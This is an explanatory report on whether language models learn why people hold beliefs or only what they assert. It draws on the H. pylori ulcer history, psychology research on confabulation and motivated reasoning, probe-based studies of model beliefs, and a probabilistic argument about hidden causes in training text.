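# Do Language Models Learn Why People Believe Things, or Only What They Say They Believe?

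## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting existing text, much of it written by people. When people write down what they believe, they often leave out the observations, arguments, loyalties and interests that led them to believe it, so a model trained on their writing might learn the beliefs without the reasons. Finding out whether it does requires experiments, but it also requires deciding what counts as a reason and what counts as learning one.

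### One sentence, four believers

Four people can write the sentence "stomach ulcers are caused by bacteria" and each believe it for a different reason. Barry Marshall, an Australian physician, believes it because of what he saw in patients and in himself. A doctor believes it because she read it in a guideline, perhaps the 1994 consensus statement from the US National Institutes of Health, *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, whose panel concluded that ulcer patients with the infection need antimicrobial drugs. Her patient believes it because he trusts her. A man who sells antibiotics believes it because it is good for business.

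The doctor, the patient and the seller are invented, but Marshall is real, and people often tell his story wrongly. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and lifestyle. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had noticed curved bacteria in about half the patients whose stomach biopsies he examined. He and Marshall then studied biopsies from 100 patients and, according to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), found the organism, *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone who had an inflamed stomach or an ulcer. In his autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, *Barry J. Marshall*, Marshall describes treating ulcer patients with antibiotics and bismuth in 1984, after which some no longer needed surgery. So he already believed the hypothesis when he swallowed the bacteria that same year. He did it because he had failed to infect an animal and other doctors would not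 accept his results.

Marshall did not get an ulcer, despite the title of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The abstract of the paper on his experiment, *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985), reports a mild illness and a case of gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) that had largely cleared up by the fourteenth day. It only proposes a link from gastritis to ulcers. Better evidence for that link came from treatment studies, in which patients were cured of their ulcers only once the bacteria were gone. The abstract also doesn't identify Marshall as the subject, mentioning only "a volunteer". Marshall (2014), in *Helicobacter pylori*, explains that he was embarrassed to admit to a self-experiment and took his coauthors' suggestion to write in the third person.

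The sentence is only roughly true. In 2005 the Nobel Assembly attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium. *Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2024), a review in the medical journal JAMA, reports the infection in about 42% of ulcer patients and a role for aspirin and similar painkillers in about 36%. *Peptic Ulcer Disease and H. pylori Infection* (2023) puts the share closer to one in five. "Bacteria cause many stomach ulcers" would be safer, and someone who believed the original sentence because of the evidence should have softened it by now.

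### Causes and justifications

An expressed belief is what a person says or writes. A held belief is what the person takes to be true, whether or not they ever say it. These need separate names because the seller's brochure would read the same whether or not he believes its claim. He may have become sincerely convinced because of his interest in the claim, or he may privately think that ulcers come from stress and repeat the claim because it helps him sell his stock.

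An evidential cause is an observation, argument or piece of testimony that leads someone to a belief by bearing on whether it is true. Marshall's biopsies are an example, and so is the doctor's guideline, because the word of people in a position to know is second-hand evidence. A motivational cause is a desire, interest, loyalty or fear that leads someone to a belief without bearing on its truth. The seller's profit is an example, because his antibiotics would sell just as well if the sentence were false and everyone believed it. The patient is harder to classify because it depends on why he trusts the doctor. The cause is evidential if he trusts her because she has been right before, and at least partly motivational if he cannot bear to doubt the only person treating him.

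A person can also have both evidence for a belief and a financial interest in it. Procter & Gamble, which made a bismuth drug, later patented much of Marshall's work and helped him patent his diagnostic tests, which brought him significant income after 1995. He had already held his belief for more than a decade, so the income did not cause it. A reader who had only a statement Marshall made in 2000 could not work this out.

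A justification is whatever supports the truth of a belief, whether or not it caused the belief. The treatment studies justify the softened form of the sentence no matter who says it. If someone challenges the seller, he may well cite those studies, and he would be right to, but they are not why he believes it.

### How a language model is made

The first and usually the largest stage of building a model is pretraining, in which developers feed it an enormous body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. For example, a medical article from 1975 raises the probability of "stress" after "stomach ulcers are caused by",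 while one from 2005 raises the probability of "bacteria". The surrounding text, such as a date or a journal's name, can help the model predict which continuation is more likely.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of helpful conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or software score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training rewards answers that people like when the scores come from people or from a second model that imitates their ratings, but it rewards correct answers when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems. Many recent models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and that the model can use to produce it.

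Actual training pipelines have more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) details each stage for the family of models of the same name. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the base model goes through pretraining, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer documents and then fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, before it branches into separate variants for further training. The developers also used about 4.9 million hours of processor time to generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model wrote.

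Commercial developers likewise train on much more than human writing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act public summary of training content* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and includes synthetic data and data from partners alongside what people wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the document that accompanied a model release in June 2026, also lists synthetic data from other models. An argument that starts from what people leave out of their writing therefore applies most directly to pretraining. It applies less directly to a stage in which a program checks the model's answers, because there the feedback does not depend on what anybody chose to write down. (Such checks are easy to build for arithmetic and hard to build for the causes of ulcers.)

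### Three things that "learning the reasons" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous, and people who disagree about whether models learn reasons may have different abilities in mind:

- (A) Knowing what reasons people have or give. The system can explain why Marshall, the doctor, the patient and the seller each believe the sentence.
- (B) Predicting how beliefs form and change. The system can forecast who will take up the belief, who will drop it, and after what.
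- (C) Holding its own answers on the basis of evidence. The system's own "yes" depends on the studies, so that discrediting the studies would tend to change it.

A system could do one of these and fail at another. Suppose a system has learned every history of the subject and can explain why each of the four believers holds the belief. Investigators then expose the main treatment studies as fraudulent, and we ask the system what each of the four will think a year later. Plausibly, Marshall would go back to his own data, the doctor would wait for a revised guideline, the patient would follow the doctor, and the seller would change his mind last, if ever. If the system instead predicted that all four would drop the belief at once, as ideal reasoners with no other evidence would, it could explain people's reasons but would still be bad at predicting their beliefs. Conversely, a statistical model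 fitted to decades of prescriptions might forecast very well how fast doctors adopt a treatment after a guideline changes, but contain no information about why the guideline changed.

Neither ability shows whether a system holds its own answers because of evidence. If asked whether bacteria cause ulcers, the well-read system will say yes and cite the studies. If it would still say yes just as confidently after all the supporting evidence had been discredited, because the sentence was so common in its training text, then the studies play the same part in its answer as they do in the seller's sales talk. Philosophers use the word "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it, and that relation is missing here. A simple program that uses trial results to compute the chance that antibiotics prevent a relapse does better in this respect, though it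 has no information about what anyone believes.

### What "belief" means when said of a model

Talk of a model's "own answers" assumes that the model has something like beliefs. In this report, a model believes something if it has a stable disposition to answer and act as if that thing were true. This definition does not require consciousness. A model that blames bacteria for ulcers when asked directly, but recommends only relaxation for a patient with an infected ulcer, has no settled belief about what causes ulcers.

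Some sceptics think even this is too much, because a language model only predicts sequences of words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they may turn out to have none.

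Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for beliefs inside the model. A common tool is the probe, a small separate program that uses only the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to predict whether the model represents that sentence as true. They set four criteria for such a representation, each a matter of degree. Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, so a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false. Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, such as the sizes of numbers and the locations of cities. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test use by changing the representation. If they push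 the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that relies on it should stop recommending umbrellas for the rain.

Existing probes had trouble meeting these standards. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that did well on simple factual statements, and found that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. They see a deeper problem in using settled facts to check a probe, as researchers must. Such facts are not only true but also accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties. This makes it hard to tell whether a model tracks the truth or only what people say.

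Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy instead. They argue that reasonableness is harder to test and that true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. This is a sensible choice for their purpose, but a representation could meet all four criteria and still leave reading (C) open. For example, a true belief that a model absorbed through repetition alone would meet them.

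Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, work from the outside. Their question is whether one number, which they infer from some of a model's outputs, predicts its other outputs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For every case they put 16 questions to the model, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. They then supposed that behind all 16 answers lies a single unobserved degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. A stated probability is z plus noise. For a yes-or-no decision,

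logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and each question has its own α and β. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers did not hang together, no single z per case would reproduce them.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could use z inferred from the stated probabilities to predict the decisions, and the reverse also worked. Their predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results for small models were much worse. One check used differently worded instructions that imply the same threshold: act if the probability exceeds 20%, treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often applied different thresholds depending on the wording, but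 these differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined in detail. Hypothetical bets therefore seem to be informative, at least for strong models, although Herrmann and Levinstein had dismissed betting as a way to elicit a model's beliefs because nobody can pay a model.

Another of Smolin and Wilder's results is a reason to use the word "stable" carefully. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each chain of thought. Roughly half the variation in the answers was due to differences between the chains of thought. Some of what a model believes, in this thin sense, is therefore specific to a particular conversation rather than stored in its parameters.

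Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call z a belief. Their method is also limited for the question of reasons, because it infers how strongly a model believes something but not where the belief came from. A seller who had become thoroughly convinced because the belief was profitable would quote odds, place bets and give advice about ulcers as consistently as Marshall would.

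## What written statements leave out

The argument that language models learn conclusions without their causes starts from the premise that people write down their conclusions more fully than what led to them. This can be true even if writers often give reasons, and even if a reader or a model could infer what they omit.

The premise bundles together three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

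- **Omission:** writers leave causes out. Testing this takes an independent record of what happened, such as an accident register or a laboratory notebook, to set beside the text.
- **Replacement:** writers give a different cause that sounds better. Testing this takes a comparison between what people say and what they say or do when the pressure to sound good is absent, or an experiment that varies the motive.
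- **Ignorance:** writers do not know the cause. Testing this takes an experiment in which somebody else controls the cause and therefore knows it better than the writer does.

The remedy depends on which claim is true in a given case. The doctor who tells her patient that bacteria caused his ulcer leaves out the guideline she read, but she would mention it if he asked. The antibiotic seller who cites treatment studies in his brochure might admit to his profits in an anonymous survey. But if the patient doesn't know whether he trusts his doctor because of her record or because he is frightened, he can only guess when asked.

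### Causes that nobody writes down

Computer scientists who tried to extract common knowledge from text found early on that writers often leave it out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it "reporting bias". A program they used extracted the statement that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the statement that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". Americans had 101,474 motorcycle crashes that year and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane. Yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

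Gordon and Van Durme explain the gap partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People don't mention that a man has two legs because the listener already assumes it. They also write more about what they value or find interesting, and this bias differs between genres, so sports writers leave out different things than encyclopedia writers do. Gordon and Van Durme also list knowledge that people hardly ever state, such as the fact that people do and say things for reasons, like getting food or avoiding loss.

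But they counted mentions of body parts and crashes, not reasons for beliefs, so applying their result to reasons is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one. A doctor who believes a guideline because guidelines are usually right has no need to write that down, since her readers would assume it. If people report reasons the way they report other facts, the reasons they write down are also a skewed sample, with too many surprising ones. Many people have written about Marshall drinking bacteria, while presumably very few doctors have described reading a consensus statement and believing it. A model need not reproduce this skew exactly. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that an earlier generation of models judged common but unstated events better than their training text would suggest, but overestimated very rare ones.

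Scientific papers should be the hardest case for the premise, because their purpose is to give grounds for a conclusion. Yet the biologist Peter Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, argued that the scientific paper is one. (He gave it as a talk in 1963, according to Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, and it was printed as *Is the Scientific Paper Fraudulent?* (1964).) He objected that the standard layout misrepresents how scientists think, not that scientists misreport facts. The results section presents observations as if the author had gathered them without any expectations, and the author waits until the discussion to pretend to wonder whether they mean anything. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with a guess, which determines which experiments they do and which observations they count as relevant, so he wanted the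 discussion moved to the front.

Medawar did not survey papers. He admitted to exaggerating somewhat and presented his view as a hypothesis for later speakers to test. Even if it is right, it supports less than it first appears to, because he also insisted that having an idea and testing it are separate acts. A paper may leave out where the idea came from and still report the test, which is often why the scientist believes the idea. Warren's first hunch about curved bacteria came from looking at slides, but the biopsies of 100 patients gave him and Marshall much better grounds for it.

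However, some of what a paper's layout hides bears on whether its claims are true. If a scientist tried twenty analyses and reported only the one that worked, a reader who knew about the other nineteen would trust the result much less. Such a paper leaves out part of the evidence as well as the story of the discovery.

### Reasons that sound better

Medawar's scientist also replaces what he leaves out with a false account of orderly progress from observation to theory. Other writers have stronger incentives to do this, and the psychologist Ziva Kunda described how it can happen without lying. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), she argued that people who want to reach a conclusion can't simply adopt it. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they fail. Their wish influences the outcome by affecting which memories they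 search, which rules they apply and how severely they judge the evidence.

In one of Kunda's own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee consumption made no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim. The contrast with the men makes it unlikely that heavy coffee drinkers are just more sceptical readers.

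Suppose one of the doubtful women writes a letter to the editor. She will probably criticise the study's methods, and her criticisms may be correct. They are also part of the cause of her doubt, since on Kunda's account she would have accepted the article if she had found nothing wrong with it. But the letter leaves out her coffee drinking, which explains why she looked so hard for flaws. Motivated reasoning therefore produces many written reasons, nearly all of them in the form of evidence, and a reader cannot tell from any one letter what made its writer look for them.

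In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. His best-known example is communist Eastern Europe, where many citizens publicly supported governments they privately disliked. Each of them could therefore underestimate how many others felt the same, which helps explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Kuran added that people who hide a preference also tend to hide the facts and arguments behind it, since voicing those would reveal the preference.

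This supports the premise in part but also complicates it, because the premise assumes that people at least write down their conclusions. Under strong enough pressure, people express beliefs they don't hold. A model that learned from newspapers published under a government that applies such pressure would learn what people were required to say. Kuran's cases involve subjects on which people can suffer for expressing the wrong opinion, so they give reason to doubt what people write about their rulers and, to a lesser extent, about their employers or their friends' politics, but little reason to doubt what they write about the boiling point of water.

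### Causes the writer does not know

Even a candid writer can give the wrong cause for a belief. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%.

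The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students thought the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports matched the pairs' real influence poorly. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have affected.

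If 10% of students name the target without a cue and 20% name it with one, roughly half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" might be a true explanation. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the cue may often have been only one necessary part of the cause, and that participants may have been right to think something else mattered more.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people get the reasons they state from a theory of what usually causes what, not from observing their own minds. They had 152 students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving the description out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact, and students who had not read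 it predicted much the same effect. Both groups apparently relied on the same plausible but wrong idea about fiction. If this is typical, people's accounts of their own motives are good evidence of what their culture regards as a sensible motive, but much weaker evidence of what moved them.

In their review, Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on opinions about school busing. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed busing in groups of three who had all been on the same side, joined by a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and brought arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned them that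 they would check. Students in a control group remembered accurately, but the converted students remembered having been against busing all along, and none of them reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

Here the cause was presumably, at least in part, an argument, so people can be unaware of evidential causes of their beliefs as well as motives they would rather not look at. A student who wrote an essay against busing the next day could have repeated the arguments that persuaded him and still been wrong about the history of his belief, because he would have presented them as support for a view he thought he had always held.

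The word-pair study shows only that the students were influenced as a group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

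Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the detection rate was at most 26%. It was no different when the two faces looked alike. On the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the alternative explanation that people were simply afraid to speak up.

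Psychologists call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction* quotes a definition on which a person confabulates when they don't know the answer to a question but, with no intention to deceive, give one instead of saying so. The experiment shows that people can do this fluently, but not that they usually do. Some participants who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling, so they had kept at least a trace of their real reason.

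### Doubts about the evidence for ignorance

Critics have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions from the start. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that the pair had reviewed earlier research selectively and that their data were vulnerable to demand characteristics, cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that someone might deny a silly-sounding influence to avoid looking foolish.

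The most serious challenge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. For each person, they then calculated the correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, it averaged 0.57. When the researchers described the rental task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' predictions averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

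Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people get it right when their general theories happen to be correct. They paid other participants to infer the weights from somebody's choices. These observers had the same general theories and could see the same behaviour, but the choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes, and five times as much for films, as the observers' inferences did. The choosers seem to have known something about themselves that outsiders didn't.

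So people are not always ignorant of what influences their choices. But Morris and colleagues told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, and then gave them a list of possible influences to rate. People writing a letter or a blog post get neither the instruction nor the list. All the influences on the list were also sensible things to consider when renting a home. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had influenced them when asked. The two sets of results are compatible if people know fairly well how they weighed the things they were considering, but know little about what else influenced them.

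*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects to the stocking study on different grounds. It argues that sceptics have confused the decision process, which introspection is about, with the psychological causes of that process. This may well defend introspection successfully, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn from text why people believe things, because that person is looking for the causes.

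### The objection that text is full of reasons

The argument so far rests mostly on bare assertions, consumer choices and brief interviews. One might object that much of what people write consists of reasons. Mathematicians publish proofs, judges explain their rulings, and politicians argue on the record. Diarists record their thoughts for no particular reader, scientists keep notebooks, and psychologists have written extensively about the motives people fail to mention.

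The objection is right about proofs, at least for readers. A reader who accepts a theorem because they followed its proof has the complete evidential cause of their belief in front of them. The proof contains little about how its author found it, but authors can't always explain that themselves. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that a key idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it.

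Court judgments are harder to assess. Courts commonly expect judges to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, so a judgment usually contains far more evidence and argument than a newspaper column with the same conclusion. For the same reason, a judge who leaned towards one party out of sympathy would be unlikely to write that down. Debates have a similar weakness, although an opponent may expose a speaker's interest. A private diary removes some of the pressure to sound good, but the converted student from the busing experiment could have kept an honest diary that evening and still have misreported what happened to him.

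Laboratory notebooks come closest to recording what is missing, because scientists write the entries before they know how the work will turn out. A notebook can preserve the failed attempts and guesses that a paper drops. But few notebooks are published, so they can make up only a small part of a model's training data.

Psychology research describes influences on people's choices that they don't report themselves. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that shoppers choose stockings because they are on the right, though shoppers don't give that reason, and a model can learn this from their article. Biographies, investigative journalism and declarations of financial interest also record other people's motives. A model can therefore learn that sellers tend to believe in what they sell even if no seller has ever said so. But this kind of text mostly describes people in general or the few individuals someone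 has investigated. A model may be able to use it to explain why a typical seller believes that bacteria cause ulcers, but still be unable to tell whether a particular seller's brochure came from profit or from the treatment studies.

The premise therefore holds more strongly in some genres than in others. It is weakest for proofs and technical argument and strongest for short statements of opinion. It is also stronger for motives than for evidence, because citing a study makes a claim more persuasive, while admitting to a financial interest usually makes it less so. Writers leave out evidence mainly when readers can take it for granted or when mentioning a failed attempt would weaken their account. How much this matters for a particular model depends on the mix of genres in its training data, which none of these studies measured.

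### The "process gap"

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue that finished papers, published code and edited images are only traces of the activity that produced them. That activity includes failed trials, abandoned approaches, other people's objections and the slow growth of judgment, and hardly anyone records it. They call the difference between producing such outputs and carrying out the activity a "process gap", and say that more traces cannot close it because traces do not record the process.

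Written statements leave out skills, such as knowing which problem is worth working on, as well as the reasons for beliefs. These skills and reasons overlap. When a scientist has tried four explanations and watched three fail, those failures are part of her evidence for the fourth, but the published version tends to leave them out.

Richardson and colleagues' argument is theoretical and rests on several assumptions. One is that intelligence consists, by definition, in the process that produces an output, so a system that matched every human output through a different process would still lack it. This is a legitimate way to use the word, but it assumes part of what a sceptic would want tested. Another assumption concerns learning. They compare a model to someone trying to learn to paint by looking at finished paintings, and conclude that neither a person nor a machine is likely to acquire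 a skill from its products alone. This is plausible for people, but whether it also holds for a system that practises prediction on trillions of words is an empirical question.

They also treat "rarely" as if it meant "cannot". They write that the process is "largely missing" from training data, which leaves room for the notebooks, drafts and public arguments that do preserve some of it. If one document in a thousand shows its author changing course, a larger collection contains more such documents. Their own article is a small example, since it ends with a statement that the ideas grew out of conversations among the authors, and that they used AI tools to help draft the text and check the reasoning for flaws.

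Richardson and colleagues do not regard the gap as permanent. They accept that written-out reasoning contributes to the answer when a problem is too hard to solve without it, and they propose systems that would revise their understanding of a problem when another system challenges it. Developers have also tried to supply the missing steps by adding written reasoning to the training data. The argument is that more finished text alone cannot close the gap. This depends on the further assumption that a process nobody wrote down leaves too few traces in the finished text for a model to reconstruct it.

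## Whether hidden causes can be inferred from text

A cause that nobody wrote down can sometimes be inferred from its effects. In 1846 astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where to look for Neptune, which nobody had yet identified. Whether a language model can similarly infer people's reasons from text depends on how much those reasons affect what people write, and on whether training rewards the model for inferring them.

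### From "not recorded" to "not learned"

Let x stand for a text and z for its hidden cause, meaning something that helped produce the text but does not appear in it. The probability of the text is then

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z),

where the sum runs over every possible value of z. Here p(z) is how common a cause is among writers, and p(x|z) is how likely a writer with that cause is to produce that text.

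Suppose people who sell antibiotics write a tenth of all texts about ulcers. 60% of their texts include the claim that bacteria cause ulcers, compared with 20% of everyone else's. The claim then appears in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24% of all texts. It would also appear in 24% if selling antibiotics made no difference and everyone made the claim in 24% of their texts. Someone who saw only the texts, with no sign of who wrote each one, could not tell which situation was the real one.

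The argument that models don't learn hidden causes can be set out in five steps:

1. The training text contains x but not z.
2. Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to x.
3. Different accounts of z can produce the same p(x).
4. Two models with the same p(x) therefore get the same score, even if only one of them has the right account of z.
5. So a model trained in this way does not learn the true z.

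The first step is true only of some genres, and the second only of pretraining. The next two are mathematics, but the conclusion does not follow. If training doesn't force a model to learn the true cause, the model may still have learned it, although good predictions don't prove that it has. Rival accounts can produce the same p(x), but we don't know how many still do once the texts get longer and contain more than one bare claim.

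### A cause that changes later text

Suppose half of all writers are led by evidence and half by motive, and both kinds assert some claim equally often. After someone publicly refutes the claim, writers led by evidence repeat it 10% of the time and writers led by motive repeat it 90% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the same percentages apply after every later refutation.

The first assertion reveals nothing about the writer, because both kinds make it equally often. A writer who repeats the claim after one refutation is led by motive with probability

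0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The best forecast that this writer will also repeat the claim after a second refutation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The training loss for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a forecast of 0.5 always has a loss of 1 bit.

| Refutations after which the writer has repeated the claim | Chance that the writer is led by motive | Best forecast of repeating it after the next one | Average cost of that forecast |
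|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 0.50 bits |

A model that ignored the writer's earlier responses would keep forecasting 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit each time. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for tracking whether a writer is led by evidence or by motive, even though no text mentions it. This reward begins only at the second refutation, and it exists only where the cause changes later text.

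Working out why someone made a claim helps a language model only if it improves the model's predictions of later text, which is a demanding condition. A seller's brochure ends soon after the claim, so knowing why he made it doesn't help predict the rest. The refutation and the seller's response also have to be in the same document as the claim, or the documents have to identify him. Otherwise the model can't connect his response to what he said before. A forum thread in which the same people argue for years is much more informative than many brochures.

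Even when the condition holds, the model learns only a difference in how people behave. I called the persistent writers in the example "led by motive", but that label does not come from their texts. Barry Marshall also kept his claim when other doctors rejected it, but he did so because of his own biopsies. A model that sorted writers only by whether they backed down would group him with the antibiotic seller.

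A rival account explains the same numbers without assuming different kinds of writer. Among writers who face two refutations, 41% repeat the claim after both, 41% after neither and 18% after just one. Exactly the same percentages would result if all writers started out alike, with a 50% chance of repeating the claim after the first refutation, and their first response became a habit, so that 82% of them did the same after the second. People would then persist because they had already taken a public stand, rather than because of a motive they had all along, as in the original account.

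A third refutation would help a little. If the habit stayed at 82%, a writer who had persisted twice would have an 89% chance of persisting again under the original account and an 82% chance under the habit account. But a habit that grew stronger at the right rate would match the original account however many refutations followed. To separate the two, someone would have to change the motive, for instance by taking away the seller's profits, and observe the result. Text sometimes records such events, as when a seller retires and then changes his mind, but a model can only use the ones people wrote about.

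### Whether text can reveal what a writer meant

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that some hidden causes cannot be inferred from text. They claim that a system trained only on linguistic form, the visible words and their order, has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and the communicative intent behind it. The intent is a hidden cause because it helps produce a text without appearing in it, so they are claiming that no amount of text is enough to infer it.

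Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting one islander's replies that it cuts the cable and takes his place. The other islander doesn't notice during small talk. Then she meets an angry bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus cannot give her useful help, because it has never observed a bear or a stick.

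The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people, who may never have discussed bears. A model's training text contains a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons, so the model could give good advice without having observed any of them, though one can still deny that it would understand the advice. But whether a model knows people's reasons or can predict how their beliefs change depends on whether it gets the answers right, and the octopus scenario gives no reason to expect failure on subjects that people have written about at length. The scenario is a better illustration of the labelling problem. An octopus that had overheard many arguments could notice that some islanders never give way and still have nothing to connect this with wanting money.

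In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein accept that pretraining rewards a model only for plausible continuations, but ask, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, whether tracking the world might help the model produce them. One of their examples is a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using the network's internal activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

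Othello is an easy case for two reasons. The board determines which moves are legal next, so it constantly affects the later text. The list of moves also determines where every piece is, so only one board fits it. A player's reason for choosing one legal move over another is harder to infer, because the same list may fit both a player who was setting a trap and one who had stopped paying attention.

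*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies the hidden-cause formula to writers. In its simplified picture, a person's beliefs and desires produce an intention to communicate, which produces a text. A model is trained only on the texts, pooled from writers with different beliefs and desires. Andreas argues that it will still sometimes infer part of a writer's state of mind, because a person who claims that rutabagas are sentient is likely to hold other unusual beliefs, and a good prediction of the next sentence has to allow for them.

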